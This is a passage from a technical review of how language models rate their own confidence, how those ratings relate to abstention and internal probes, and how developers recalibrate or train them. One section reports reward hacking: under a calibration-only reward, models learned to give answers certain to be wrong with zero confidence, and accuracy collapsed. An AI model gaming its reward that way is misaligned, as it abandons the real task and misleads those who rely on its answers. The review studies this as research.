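Reflecting on effort rather than confidence raised accuracy by 4.2 points for Claude, 1.2 for DeepSeek and 0.2 or less for GPT and Gemini. It lowered LLaMA's accuracy by 0.8 points. Bhattacharyya and colleagues call the improvements substantial for all models, but that description mainly fits Claude and DeepSeek.

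Reflection may also have changed the answers. If DeepSeek had kept the same answers and only chosen which to withhold, an F1 of 0.48 could have raised its accuracy from 38.2% to at most about 47%, but it reached 53.4% when it reflected on all three ratings. Gemini's ratings before answering were informative, but it hardly ever abstained, so the information went unused.

### Ratings and the decision to commit

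Ratings separate correct answers from wrong ones only weakly, so they may also measure something else. Kumaran suggests that they measure how likely the model is to keep its answer.

In the first phase of the experiment, the model answered a question and then, in a separate request, rated its confidence. These prompts did not mention abstaining. In the second phase, the model was shown the question and its earlier answer and asked whether to give that answer to the user or abstain. The standard second-phase prompt included a warning that some questions had no correct option and that it was better to be safe than sorry. Without the warning, GPT-4o's abstention rate on SimpleQA fell from 72% to 35%, but the main results were similar.

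Kumaran then scored each set of ratings twice, once for how well it predicted the decision and once for how well it predicted correctness:

gap = AUROC for abstention − AUROC for correctness

Over 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating format, ratings predicted the later decision better than they predicted correctness, by an average of 0.16 AUROC. For token probabilities in models without written reasoning, the average gap was 0.015, too small to distinguish from zero. Gemma 4 on SimpleQA had one of the largest gaps. Its class ratings had an AUROC of 0.80 for the decision but only 0.53 for correctness, while its token probabilities had 0.62 for the decision and 0.66 for correctness.

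A gap like this can arise even when a rating is nothing more than a calibrated estimate of being correct. Suppose a model rates 50 answers at 0.8 and 50 at 0.6, with perfect calibration, so that 40 of the first group and 30 of the second are correct. If it commits to every answer rated 0.8 and abstains on the rest, the ratings predict its decisions perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. Their AUROC for correctness is 0.38 lower, at 0.62, because some answers rated 0.8 are wrong and many rated 0.6 are right.

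Kumaran tried to rule out this explanation by removing the information that ratings share with token probabilities. For each model and question set without written reasoning, the analysis fits a straight line:

rating = α + β × token score + ε

The residual ε is the part of the rating that the token score doesn't account for. Kumaran reasons that if a rating is only a noisy estimate of correctness, the residual should predict nothing. If the rating also includes a separate readiness to commit, the residual should predict the decision but not correctness. The class ratings fit the second pattern, with the residual reaching a median AUROC of 0.64 for the decision and 0.49 for correctness.

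In four of the eight combinations, the residual's AUROC for correctness was below 0.5, so wrong answers tended to have higher residuals than correct ones. Kumaran takes this reversal as strong evidence that the residual isn't just extra information about correctness. But the subtraction can cause a reversal by itself. When two answers have the same rating, the one with the higher token score has the lower residual. Correct answers tend to have higher token scores, so among answers with the same rating, the correct ones tend to have lower residuals.

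The effect is clearest in Gemma 4's 0–100 ratings on MMLU-Pro. Nearly all of them were 100, and their residual had an AUROC of 0.215 for correctness, close to 1 minus the token score's AUROC of 0.79. The ten-class ratings also contain many ties, so the same effect probably lowers their results by an unknown amount.

Another of Kumaran's analyses avoids this problem by predicting correctness from the ratings and the token score together. The token score alone accounted for 42% to 87% of the variation that the predictors explained, while the ratings typically added about 2% beyond the other scores. These models' ratings therefore seem to have added little information about correctness.

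It is less clear that the residual shows a separate readiness to commit, because noise in an estimate can also affect decisions based on it. Suppose the token scores give the exact chance that each answer is correct, 0.8 for half the answers and 0.6 for the other half, but the model misjudges each chance by 0.15, up or down at random. Its ratings are then 0.95 or 0.65 for the better answers and 0.75 or 0.45 for the others. If it commits to answers rated above 0.7, it commits whenever the error is upwards and abstains whenever the error is downwards. The residual is this error, so it predicts the decision perfectly but does not predict correctness at all. Kumaran attributes this pattern to readiness to commit, but in this example it comes only from errors in the model's estimate of its chance of being correct.

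The residual analysis therefore shows that part of the rating is associated with the later decision but has little to do with correctness. It can't show whether that part is a readiness to commit or a mistaken estimate, and Kumaran accepts that a subjective estimate can count as confidence without being accurate. The distinction makes little difference when converting ratings into probabilities, because no increasing mapping can remove this part of the rating.

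Kumaran also examined the internal activations of two Gemma models using linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's activations. In Gemma 4, activations recorded just after the answer predicted, with an AUROC of 0.94, whether the model would later abstain, even though it had not yet seen the prompt about abstaining. The same activations predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.66. Some difference is expected, since the model makes the decision itself, while correctness depends on facts it may not have learned. Activations from the end of the question, before the model answered, predicted the decision with an AUROC of only 0.68, so most of this signal seems to appear once the model has an answer to evaluate.

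Kumaran found the direction in Gemma 4's activations that distinguished highly rated answers from poorly rated ones, and removed the part it shared with token probabilities. Pushing the activations towards the low-confidence end made the model abstain more often. This is good evidence that whatever produces the ratings also influences the decision to abstain, but a mistaken estimate of correctness could have the same effect.

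### Ratings of inner states

When a model rates its confidence in an answer, the answer is already right or wrong, and asking for the rating can't change that, even if it changes what happens inside the model. A rating of the model's own mood has no outcome to check, so its calibration is undefined. Researchers can still study its validity, meaning whether it measures the intended state.

In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) collected self-ratings of happiness, interest, focus and impulsivity from eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each model had 100 ten-turn conversations with another model playing the user. At every turn, they asked for a rating from 0 to 9, such as how happy the model was "right now", and averaged the ten digits, weighting each by its token probability. They then removed the question so that it couldn't affect the rest of the conversation.

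The researchers compared the ratings with probes. To make the happiness probe, for example, they had a model answer neutral questions while acting happy or sad and found the direction that separated the two sets of activations. The probes seem to capture something real, because when the researchers pushed a model's activations along one of these directions, another model could identify which response was, say, happier, with a median accuracy of 82%.

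The ratings were only weakly related to probe scores from before the rating question. When the probe score during the model's previous response was one standard deviation higher, the rating was on average 0.02 to 0.11 standard deviations higher, depending on the state. For probe scores at the start of the model's reply to the rating question, the corresponding increase was 0.09 to 0.33. Measuring at the start of a reply does not by itself explain the stronger link, because probe scores at the start of the next ordinary reply were as weakly related to the ratings as those from before the question.

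Asking the question also shifted the probe scores by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, compared with an ordinary turn. A question about the length of the model's last response caused a shift of the same size, so the shift doesn't depend on asking about feelings. A system that stored the rating as the model's state during the conversation would be recording something closer to the model's state after an interruption.

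Between the first and tenth turns of a conversation, the ratings of happiness, interest and focus rose on average, while the probe scores for all three fell.

The ratings were also not specific to the state being rated. The eight models each rated four states, and the rating was most strongly associated with the matching probe in only 9 of the 32 combinations. LLaMA 8B's happiness rating had an association of 0.77 with the interest probe and 0.10 with the happiness probe. Ratings of the model's own state were also related almost as closely to its ratings of the user's state as to its ratings of "the assistant", another name for the model itself.

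Pushing a model's activations from one end of a probe's direction to the other moved the matching rating by an average of 0.9 to 2.1 points, depending on the state. The models therefore appear to use the information the probes detect when they choose a rating, but that information is mostly about their state after the question is asked.

Martorell and Bianchi acknowledge several limits. The probes may measure the mood a model expresses rather than any mood it has. The probe score after the question comes from the same computation as the rating, so it may partly reflect the number the model is about to give. They used only one wording for each state and did not let the models reason before answering. Larger models did no better at reporting their earlier state, but the largest tested had 27 billion parameters, and much larger models might behave differently.

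### How people compare

People's ratings have some of the same weaknesses. Bhattacharyya and colleagues review studies which found that students tend to overestimate their results after a test, and that large models, like people, are overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones. On short logic problems, people's confidence ratings predicted whether they were right better than their effort ratings did, while their effort ratings better predicted how long they took. For models, effort ratings were often the better predictor of correctness. The models and the people did different tasks, so this difference needs a direct comparison before anyone relies on it.

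Human confidence also guides behaviour. In experiments Kumaran cites, it predicted when people would change their minds and how cautiously they would make their next choice. One theory is that people construct their confidence after choosing, using cues such as how easily the answer came to mind. Kumaran suggests models may do something similar. But the human experiments typically did not test whether confidence predicts a later decision better than it predicts correctness, so it is unknown whether people show the same gap as models.

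Asking can affect people too. Martorell and Bianchi cite research in which people's bodily reactions to an emotional situation depended on whether someone asked them how they felt.

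## Learning the mapping from known outcomes

A fixed rule assigns a probability to each rating before anyone has checked an answer. A developer who has questions with known answers can instead estimate those probabilities from the outcomes.

### Storing the observed accuracy

The simplest correction replaces each rating with the share of answers with that rating that were correct. In the running example of 1,000 answers, the model was right on 340 of the 400 answers it rated 5, so the software stores 0.85 for every later 5. A 4 becomes 0.65, and so on down to 0.20 for a 1. The Brier score falls to 0.1893, from 0.2035 with linear rescaling and 0.1916 with midpoints. AUROC stays at 0.694 because the mapping doesn't change the order of the ratings.

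No other mapping from these five ratings has a lower Brier score on these answers, because the average of a group of outcomes is the single prediction with the smallest mean squared error. The table will do slightly worse on new answers because it contains sampling error. Only 20 answers had a rating of 1, and 4 of them were correct. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for shares in small samples, gives a 95% range of about 0.08 to 0.42 for the true accuracy at that rating. That range includes the 0.35 observed at rating 2. For a rating of 5, the range is only 0.81 to 0.88.

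To see what these errors cost, suppose the shares in the example are the model's true accuracies and a developer estimates them from N labelled answers, spread over the ratings in the same proportions. The expected Brier score on new answers is then

0.1893 + Σ p_r(1 − p_r) / N

where p_r is the accuracy at rating r. The sum is 0.99, so the score is 0.190 with 1,000 labels and 0.199 with 100. The midpoint rule, which needs no labels, scores 0.192, and the table overtakes it only at about 430 labels. Midpoints do this well because the invented model is only mildly overconfident. For a severely overconfident model like Gemma3-1B, a few dozen labels would be enough to beat them.

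A common remedy for small counts is Beta smoothing, which adds some imaginary answers to the real ones:

stored value = (k + a) / (n + a + b)

Here k of the n answers were correct, and a and b are the numbers of imaginary correct and wrong answers. When a and b are both 1, a rating with 0 correct answers out of 3 gets 0.20 instead of 0, so later evidence can still change it. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) describes a more elaborate version, Bayesian binning, which puts a Beta distribution on each group's accuracy and averages over several possible groupings.

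The choice of a and b matters most for the rarest ratings, which are usually the low ones. Suppose a developer gives every rating ten imaginary answers, set at the model's overall accuracy of 0.688. A rating of 1 with 0 correct out of 2 becomes 0.57, while a 2 with 14 correct out of 40 becomes 0.42, so the smoothing reverses their order. Centring each rating's imaginary answers on its midpoint avoids this. For a rating of 1, that means one correct and nine wrong, which gives 0.08.

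### Isotonic regression and logistic scaling

Small samples can also put the observed accuracies in the wrong order. Isotonic regression repairs this by merging neighbouring ratings until accuracy never falls as the rating rises. An invented sample of 100 answers shows how it works:

| Rating | Correct / answers | Observed accuracy | After merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 / 2 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1 / 4 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
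| 3 | 10 / 14 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 24 / 40 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 34 / 40 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The accuracies for ratings 1 and 2 are out of order, so the method combines their answers and gives both ratings 2/6, or 0.33. It does the same with ratings 3 and 4, which both get 34/54, or 0.63. If a merged group had a higher accuracy than the rating above it, the method would merge again. The result is the best-fitting sequence that never decreases, but it has only three distinct values. If the model really is more accurate at 4 than at 3, the mapping has lost that information and AUROC will fall.

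Isotonic regression can also give extreme values for very small groups. If the model gives its top rating only three times and is right each time, the stored value for that rating is 1. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026), a tutorial on correcting confidence scores, requires at least ten answers per group for its lookup table but notes that its isotonic fit has no such minimum. A developer can smooth the counts before merging groups.

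Logistic scaling, or Platt scaling, fits a smooth curve instead of a separate value for each rating:

stored value = σ(a × logit(c) + b)

Here c is an initial score, logit(c) is ln(c/(1 − c)), and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts the result back to a probability. Midpoints are a better starting point than linear scores because the logit is infinite when c is 0 or 1. Fitting the curve to the 1,000 answers in the running example gives a = 0.77 and b close to 0. The five ratings become 0.16, 0.34, 0.50, 0.66 and 0.84, with a Brier score of 0.1894. A slope a below 1 pulls the scores towards 0.5, and b moves them all up or down.

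The curve requires estimating two numbers instead of the table's five. With 100 labels, its expected Brier score on new answers is about 0.193, compared with 0.199 for the table. But the curve assumes that accuracy follows a logistic shape. If accuracy were 0.50 for every rating from 1 to 4 and 0.95 for 5, no logistic curve through these midpoints would fit well.

Leaving out b gives temperature scaling, which can never move a score from above 0.5 to below it. Shen shows why this fails for small models that state high confidence and are usually wrong. If every score is above 0.5 and accuracy is below 0.5, ECE must exceed 0.5 minus the accuracy at any temperature. For Gemma3-1B on science questions, temperature scaling left an ECE of 0.262, while logistic scaling reached 0.030.

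### Choosing a correction for a short scale

The logistic curve tends to do better in tests on stated confidence, though only slightly when there are plenty of labels. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) fitted each correction on half of a set of answers and measured ECE on the other half. NQ-Open, like PopQA, is a set of factual questions.

| Model and questions | Uncorrected | Logistic | Isotonic | Grouped lookup |
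|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, PopQA | 0.568 | 0.008 | 0.075 | 0.147 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, NQ-Open | 0.507 | 0.036 | 0.057 | 0.191 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, MMLU | 0.176 | 0.026 | 0.078 | 0.232 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, NQ-Open | 0.555 | 0.016 | 0.054 | 0.033 |

The grouped lookup made Llama's calibration on MMLU worse. A table with one entry per rating and a few hundred answers per entry should not do that, so the cause is probably how the groups were formed or how few answers some of them held. In *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026), which had larger training sets, replacing the logistic curve with a lookup or isotonic regression changed ECE by only 0.01 to 0.03.

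Shen fitted logistic and isotonic corrections with 200 labels for 11 models on two question sets. Both lowered ECE in 21 of the 22 cases. The exception was Qwen2.5-14B on science questions, whose ECE of 0.023 was so low that estimation error outweighed any improvement. Shen says that calibration improved in every case, but the results for this model contradict that. The logistic curve kept all the distinct confidence levels, while isotonic regression reduced them from an average of 20.2 to 5.3, and in the worst cases to one.

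Isotonic regression can sometimes work with fewer labels. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026) found that 50 labels were often enough to calibrate scores computed from token probabilities on mathematics questions, although the number needed depended on how hard the questions were.

For a scale of about five points, a smoothed lookup table is a sensible default once there are several hundred labels, because it assumes nothing about the spacing between ratings. Isotonic merging is worth adding if rare ratings come out in the wrong order. The logistic curve is safer with a hundred labels or fewer, or with a 0–100 scale on which most numbers rarely occur.

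A rating can have a low ECE after correction and still be useless. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) used logistic scaling and a related method on nine datasets, and often reduced a variant of ECE from above 0.4 to below 0.03. But the corrected scores clustered near the overall rate, and the Brier scores remained high. The paper treats this as a weakness of the two methods, but it may equally be a weakness of the ratings, since a rating that barely separates right from wrong should end up close to the average. Comparing the corrected Brier score with the Brier score from always storing the overall accuracy would show how much information is left.

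### When the outcome is itself a rating

So far the outcome has been whether an answer is correct. Many systems instead use a model to predict a label on an ordered scale, such as the number of stars a customer gave with a review. The outcome is then the true label, and the software needs a probability for each possible label. If the model is right 60% of the time when it predicts 3 stars, that figure doesn't show whether the other 40% of those reviews had 2 stars or 5.

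The mapping has to be fitted to the quantity it will be used to estimate. In *LAVA*, Chen, McCormick and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 read interviews with bereaved families and list up to five likely causes of death, each with high, medium or low confidence. They fitted separate weights for each confidence level so that the predicted totals for each cause matched those in the training data. For adults, this raised the average accuracy score for the totals from 0.73 to 0.77, although the score fell from 0.58 to 0.53 at one of the six sites. The weights are not probabilities that a given diagnosis is right, because errors in opposite directions cancel in the totals.

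Proportional-odds regression is the classic method for predicting an ordered label. Like the ordered-probit model, it places each case on a hidden line and estimates the boundaries between labels. Vargas and colleagues give the formula:

P(label ≤ q) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(b_q − f)))

Here b_q is the upper boundary of label q, and f is the position of the case, such as the model's rating multiplied by a fitted slope. The probability of a single label is the formula's value at that label minus its value at the label below. Suppose the four boundaries between five labels are −2, −1, 0.5 and 2. A case at f = 1 has probabilities of 0.05, 0.07, 0.26, 0.35 and 0.27 for labels 1 to 5. At f = 2, they are 0.02, 0.03, 0.14, 0.32 and 0.50.

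The boundaries come from the data, so the steps between labels can be unequal. The method is named for its main assumption, that raising f by 1 multiplies the odds of being at or below any boundary by the same factor, 0.37. That assumption would be wrong for a model that distinguishes bad reviews from average ones but can't tell good from excellent. Vargas and colleagues also test an asymmetric curve for cases where the probability rises slowly at first and sharply near 1.

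### CORDIAL

Proportional-odds regression reduces the model's output to one position. Wang, Wang and Halgamuge (2026), in *CORDIAL*, start from the full distribution that a model's token probabilities give over the labels, and treat it as a reading from a faulty instrument. The correction has five parameters:

- Temperature, τ, spreads out a distribution that is too concentrated.
- Offset, d, moves every reading up or down the scale.
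- Gain, s, stretches readings that are too close together or squeezes ones that are too far apart.
- Concentration, κ, sets how tightly the true labels cluster around the corrected reading.
- Strength, ρ, sets how much the result depends on the reading rather than on the overall frequency of each label.

If q(y) is the model's probability for label y after the temperature correction, and π(z) is the overall frequency of label z, the main version computes

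p(z) = ρ × Σ q(y)·G(z | s·y + d) + (1 − ρ) × π(z)

where G is a bell-shaped distribution over the labels, proportional to e^(−κ(z − c)²) and centred on c = s·y + d.

A simpler correction would keep only a reliability weight β and store βq(z) + (1 − β)π(z), but it cannot fix an error that always goes in the same direction. Suppose a model puts all its probability on 3 stars whenever the customer gave 4, and 20% of all reviews have 4 stars. With a weight of 0.7, the true label gets 0.3 × 0.20, or 0.06. Lowering the weight to 0 raises this to 0.20, so the system does best by ignoring the model, even though the model's output identifies the right label perfectly. With the offset, gain and concentration all set to 1 and the strength set to 0.9, the formula above gives 4 stars a probability of 0.53.

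Such errors were common in the tests, which used Amazon reviews in three product categories and video transcripts with seven levels of sentiment. The main model, Qwen2.5-7B, tended to give reviews too few stars and to rate the sentiment of transcripts as too extreme. It was also overconfident. Its most likely label had an average probability of 0.92 to 0.96 but was correct for 66% to 75% of reviews and 32% of transcripts.

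The table gives the log loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability assigned to the true label, so lower is better. Dirichlet calibration is much more flexible, with 30 parameters for five labels and 56 for seven.

| Method | Music reviews, 20 labels | 200 labels | Transcripts, 20 labels | 200 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1.339 | 1.339 | 5.806 | 5.806 |
| Temperature only | 0.693 | 0.544 | 1.682 | 1.662 |
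| Proportional odds | 0.787 | 0.454 | 1.540 | 1.186 |
| Dirichlet | 0.982 | 0.449 | 2.020 | 1.221 |
| Combination without CORDIAL's formula | 0.519 | 0.426 | 1.383 | 1.183 |
| CORDIAL | 0.473 | 0.420 | 1.330 | 1.172 |

For music reviews with 20 labels, CORDIAL's log loss corresponds to a typical probability of 0.62 for the true label, against 0.26 with no correction. CORDIAL, in the last row, combines several versions of the five-parameter formula with temperature scaling, proportional-odds regression and another standard method. The row above it is the fairest comparison because it has the same combination without the formula. The formula's contribution is real but modest, and the combination without it needs 28 to 54 labels to match CORDIAL with 20. Replacing the formula with a reliability weight or a free table of corrections brought almost no gain over that combination, which suggests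 that the particular five parameters matter.

Across the four models and four datasets, CORDIAL had the lowest log loss in 76 of 80 settings with 5 to 100 labelled examples. With 20 labelled examples, it clearly reversed the order of predictions for some neighbouring labels in at most 10% of fits, compared with 45% to 70% for Dirichlet calibration. Putting the labelled examples in the model's prompt instead gave similar accuracy but a log loss more than twice as high.

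Freer methods win in the end, because five parameters can't describe every pattern of error. Dirichlet calibration first took a clear lead at 500 labels for two of the review categories, 1,000 for music and 2,000 for the transcripts. Wang, Wang and Halgamuge explain this with a rule of thumb. Each fitted parameter adds about 1/(2n) to the expected log loss with n labels, so the simpler method wins while

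n < (d_u − d_s) / (2δ)

where d_u and d_s are the numbers of parameters in the freer and the simpler method, and δ is the advantage the freer method would have with unlimited data. For music reviews, δ was about 0.018, which gives (30 − 5)/0.036, or roughly 700 labels. The predictions were within a factor of two of the observed crossovers. They used values of δ measured in the same experiments, though, so a developer with 20 labels could not have made them in advance.

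The offset can also vary between people. Some customers give 5 stars to anything that works, and others almost never do. Fitting a separate offset for each user improved the predictions once the system had at least eleven of that user's earlier texts.

### Why a rating has no fixed probability

A mapping that is accurate on one set of questions can be badly wrong on another, even if the model uses its ratings in exactly the same way. The reason is Bayes' rule. In the running example, 340 of the 688 correct answers had a rating of 5, or 49.4%. So did 60 of the 312 wrong answers, or 19.2%. A 5 is therefore 2.57 times as common among correct answers as among wrong ones. This likelihood ratio is what the rating contributes, and the probability also depends on how often the model is right overall:

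odds of being correct = likelihood ratio × overall odds of being correct

An overall accuracy of 0.688 gives overall odds of 2.21. Multiplying by the ratio of 2.57 gives odds of 5.67, or a probability of 0.85. If harder questions lower overall accuracy to 0.40 and the ratio stays the same, the odds become 0.67 × 2.57 = 1.71, and the same rating corresponds to a probability of only 0.63.

| Rating | Likelihood ratio | Probability at 68.8% accuracy | Probability at 40% accuracy |
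|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 2.57 | 0.85 | 0.63 |

An answer rated 4 is probably right on easier questions but probably wrong on harder ones, so a threshold chosen on one set of questions, such as TriviaQA, can fail on another, such as PopQA.

The model will give lower ratings to harder questions, but this will correct only a little of the problem if its ratings discriminate poorly between correct and wrong answers. In the running example, the average midpoint score is 0.77 for correct answers and 0.63 for wrong ones. When accuracy falls by 29 percentage points, the average score therefore falls by only 0.29 × 0.14, or 4 points. Wang and colleagues, who studied confidence in reasoning models, found a similar pattern in a model trained to state calibrated confidence. Its accuracy was 39.1%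 lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. Shen's results also fit this explanation. The median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model and question set, so calibration improved with model size mainly because accuracy rose towards a nearly constant rating.

If the likelihood ratios do hold, the developer only has to estimate overall accuracy on the new questions and recalculate the odds to adapt the mapping to them. In logistic scaling, this changes b but not a. If accuracy falls from 68.8% to 40%, b drops by 1.20.

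These ratios don't always stay the same, however. If correct answers had the same distribution of ratings on both sets of questions, and wrong answers did too, AUROC would be the same on both. In Kumaran's tests, GPT-OSS-120B's AUROC fell sharply on expert-level questions, so adjusting for overall accuracy would not have been enough for that model. Ma and colleagues found that fitted mappings often transferred well in one direction between two datasets or models but not in the other. Checking a mapping reliably therefore requires labels from the new questions.

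### Training the model's ratings

Recalibration assigns each rating a probability based on how often the model was right when it gave that rating. A developer can instead decide that a 7 out of 10 means 0.7 and train the model until its ratings fit. In an early example from 2022, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans trained GPT-3 to state its confidence in an answer, using the model's observed accuracy as the target.

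Supervised training of this kind needs a target for every example, and nobody can observe the probability that a single answer is correct. Reinforcement learning avoids this by rewarding the model according to a proper scoring rule, which pays best on average when the stated confidence equals the true probability. The Brier score is one such rule. If an answer has probability p of being correct and the model states q, the expected penalty is

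p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

which is lowest when q = p. The rule also works on an ordinal scale once each rating has a number. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, prove that the best rating is then one of the two allowed values on either side of p.

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) trained models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10, using a logarithmic scoring rule. With q as the rating divided by 10, the reward is ln(q) for a correct answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, with a limit to keep it finite. A model with a 70% chance of being right loses 0.61 on average by answering 7 and 0.76 by answering 9. After training on trivia questions, Llama 3 8B's ECE fell from 0.346 to 0.023. Its AUROC rose from 0.586 to 0.859, which no increasing mapping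 of the original ratings could have achieved. A classifier trained on the model's internal activations reached 0.817, so much of the information needed was probably already in the model but missing from its ratings.

The model generated its answers before the rating step, and the reward applied only to the rating. This separation matters because the Brier rule alone can favor wrong answers. A model that reports 30% confidence in an answer with a 30% chance of being right has an expected penalty of 0.21, but it can reduce the penalty to zero by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong with a confidence of 0. When Tan and colleagues rewarded a small Qwen model for calibration alone while letting training change its answers, its accuracy fell almost to zero on every dataset.

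Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, solve this by adding a point for each correct answer:

reward = z − (q − z)²

where z is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. With honest confidence, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p), which equals p². It rises with p, so the model does best by giving its most likely answer and rating it honestly. Doubling the Brier penalty breaks this, because the expected reward becomes 2p² − p, which is negative whenever p is below 0.5. Tan and colleagues tested that version on questions from which they had removed some of the source material. Accuracy on the hardest ones fell from 21% to 10%, compared with a model rewarded only for correct answers. On one set of mathematics problems it collapsed to zero, yet on another it hardly changed.

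A sound incentive doesn't guarantee good training either. One of the rewards that Tan and colleagues proved safe reduced accuracy from 53% to 33% on the easier problems in a mathematics dataset.

Another obstacle is that reinforcement learning can reward only the ratings a model gives. Wang and colleagues found that three models gave confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses. They prove that the training signal for changing a rating's frequency is proportional to that frequency, so training mostly shifts probability among a few high numbers. Their method, CalibSFT, first trains the model on examples with a wide range of confidence values. The target for each response is halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the outcome of that response (1 if correct, 0 if wrong). If the model solves a problem in 3 attempts out of 10, correct responses get a target of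 0.65 and wrong ones 0.15, so the average across all 10 is still 0.30.

CalibSFT improved calibration and discrimination with all five reinforcement learning methods tested, and it worked with four confidence formats. After training on mathematics, AUROC on other kinds of question was 0.68 with the words "low", "medium" and "high", 0.69 with whole numbers from 0 to 9, and 0.71 with probabilities. Once training had given its points a meaning, the ten-point ordinal scale therefore discriminated almost as well as probabilities, and it had the lowest ECE, at 0.167.

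### Trained ratings on new tasks

The table compares models before and after training. Calibration improves mostly on questions like those used in training. AUROC is a better guide than ECE to whether the model has learned something general, because a change in overall accuracy can affect ECE by itself.

| Study and training questions | Test questions | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bani-Harouni and colleagues, trivia | Trivia | 0.346 → 0.023 | 0.59 → 0.86 |
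| | Medical exams | 0.448 → 0.115 | 0.51 → 0.66 |
| | Common sense | 0.282 → 0.293 | 0.54 → 0.64 |
| Damani and colleagues, multi-step factual | Multi-step factual | 0.53 → 0.03 | 0.54 → 0.69 |
| | Six other sets | 0.40 → 0.21 | 0.54 → 0.68 |
| Damani and colleagues, mathematics | Mathematics | 0.39 → 0.10 | 0.56 → 0.67 |
| | Five other sets | 0.45 → 0.25 | 0.53 → 0.60 |

AUROC improved on every set of test questions, so the models learned more than the average difficulty of the training questions. But ECE on new tasks usually stayed above 0.2, and it did not improve for common-sense questions. *CALIBER*, which trains ratings given before and after reasoning, also improved calibration on new science and trivia questions but did not eliminate calibration error.

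Damani and colleagues also checked whether the model's confidence ratings were coherent. If a model gives different answers to the same question on different attempts, and only one can be right, its confidence in them should sum to no more than 1. On questions like those in training, the sums clustered around 1. On new tasks they exceeded 1, though by less than for a model rewarded only for correct answers.

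In the same experiments, training on correctness alone left ECE at 0.37 on the training task and worsened it from 0.40 to 0.46 on the six other sets. Asking that model to analyse its uncertainty before rating itself reduced ECE on those six sets only to 0.39.

Developers can also combine training with recalibration. After training a model's ratings, they can label a few hundred answers from the new task and fit a lookup table or logistic curve to them. This removes much of the remaining calibration error, and a strictly increasing correction preserves the full AUROC gain from training. Developers usually can't retrain a model this way if it is available only through a commercial service, so the table or curve may be their only option. Recalibration also takes less computation. Each of Bani-Harouni and colleagues' training runs took seven days on a data-centre graphics processor, while a lookup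 table needs only a count of right and wrong answers.

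## Inferring one belief from several reports

A model can rate a claim, state a numerical probability for it, and choose between actions whose payoffs depend on whether it is true. These replies can disagree. Suppose a model calls it "somewhat likely" that a patient has kidney disease and gives a probability of 0.6, but declines a bet that gains two points if the patient has the disease and loses one point if not. At a probability of 0.6, the bet gains 0.8 points on average, so declining it conflicts with the stated probability. A developer could store one of the three replies and ignore the others, or treat all three as noisy signs of one hidden degree of belief and estimate it from them together.

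In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) call this hidden quantity z, a number between 0 and 1. They ask whether the z inferred from some of a model's replies predicts its other replies.

### From hidden belief to replies

Each kind of reply gets its own equation, which gives the chance of every possible reply for a given z. For a Likert-style reply, the equation is an ordered logit:

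P(reply ≤ k) = σ(τ_k − β × logit(z))

The cutpoints τ_k mark the boundaries between neighbouring options, and β, which must be positive, sets how closely the reply follows the belief. The formula is the same as in proportional-odds regression, except that it predicts the model's reply instead of the true label.

A stated probability follows a Beta distribution:

stated probability ~ Beta(zφ, (1 − z)φ)

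Its mean is z, and a larger φ means less scatter. With φ at 20, a belief of 0.7 produces stated probabilities that average 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.10.

For a yes-or-no decision, the equation is logistic:

logit P(act) = α + β × logit(z)

Each question has its own α and β. The model's decision threshold for a question is z = σ(−α/β), where it is as likely to act as not.

The Beta equation also fixes the scale of z, using the model's stated probabilities rather than outcomes. A z of 0.7 is the belief at which those probabilities average 0.7. Without the equation, one could shift or stretch logit(z), adjust the cutpoints and slopes to compensate, and get exactly the same predictions, so a z of 0.7 would have no particular meaning.

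Smolin and Wilder choose the parameters that make the replies in a set of training cases most probable. For a new case, they combine the replies using Bayes' rule:

P(z | replies) ∝ P(z) × Π P(reply_j | z)

Multiplying the terms assumes that the replies are independent once z is known, so that z accounts for everything they have in common.

### What one Likert reply adds

In an invented example, β is 2, the cutpoints are −3, −1, 1 and 3, and z can take only five values, all equally likely beforehand. (Smolin and Wilder allow any value between 0 and 1 and estimate from the data how common each is.) The model replies "somewhat likely", the fourth of five options, and then declines the two-for-one bet. The decision threshold is 1/3, the probability at which the bet breaks even, and the slope is 3.

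| z | Chance of replying "somewhat likely" | Probability of z after that reply | After the model also declines the bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.06 |
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| 0.7 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| 0.9 | 0.17 | 0.18 | below 0.001 |

The Likert reply raises the average of z from 0.50 to 0.66 but leaves a lot of uncertainty. Declining the bet then lowers the average to 0.39. Without the Likert reply, declining the bet would have lowered it to 0.20.

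The result depends on the cutpoints. If all four were lower by 2, as they might be for a model that readily says "somewhat likely", the same reply would leave the average at 0.50. Linear rescaling would store 0.75 for both models. This method estimates the cutpoints from data by comparing a model's Likert replies with its stated probabilities and decisions on many cases.

### Testing the idea on nine models

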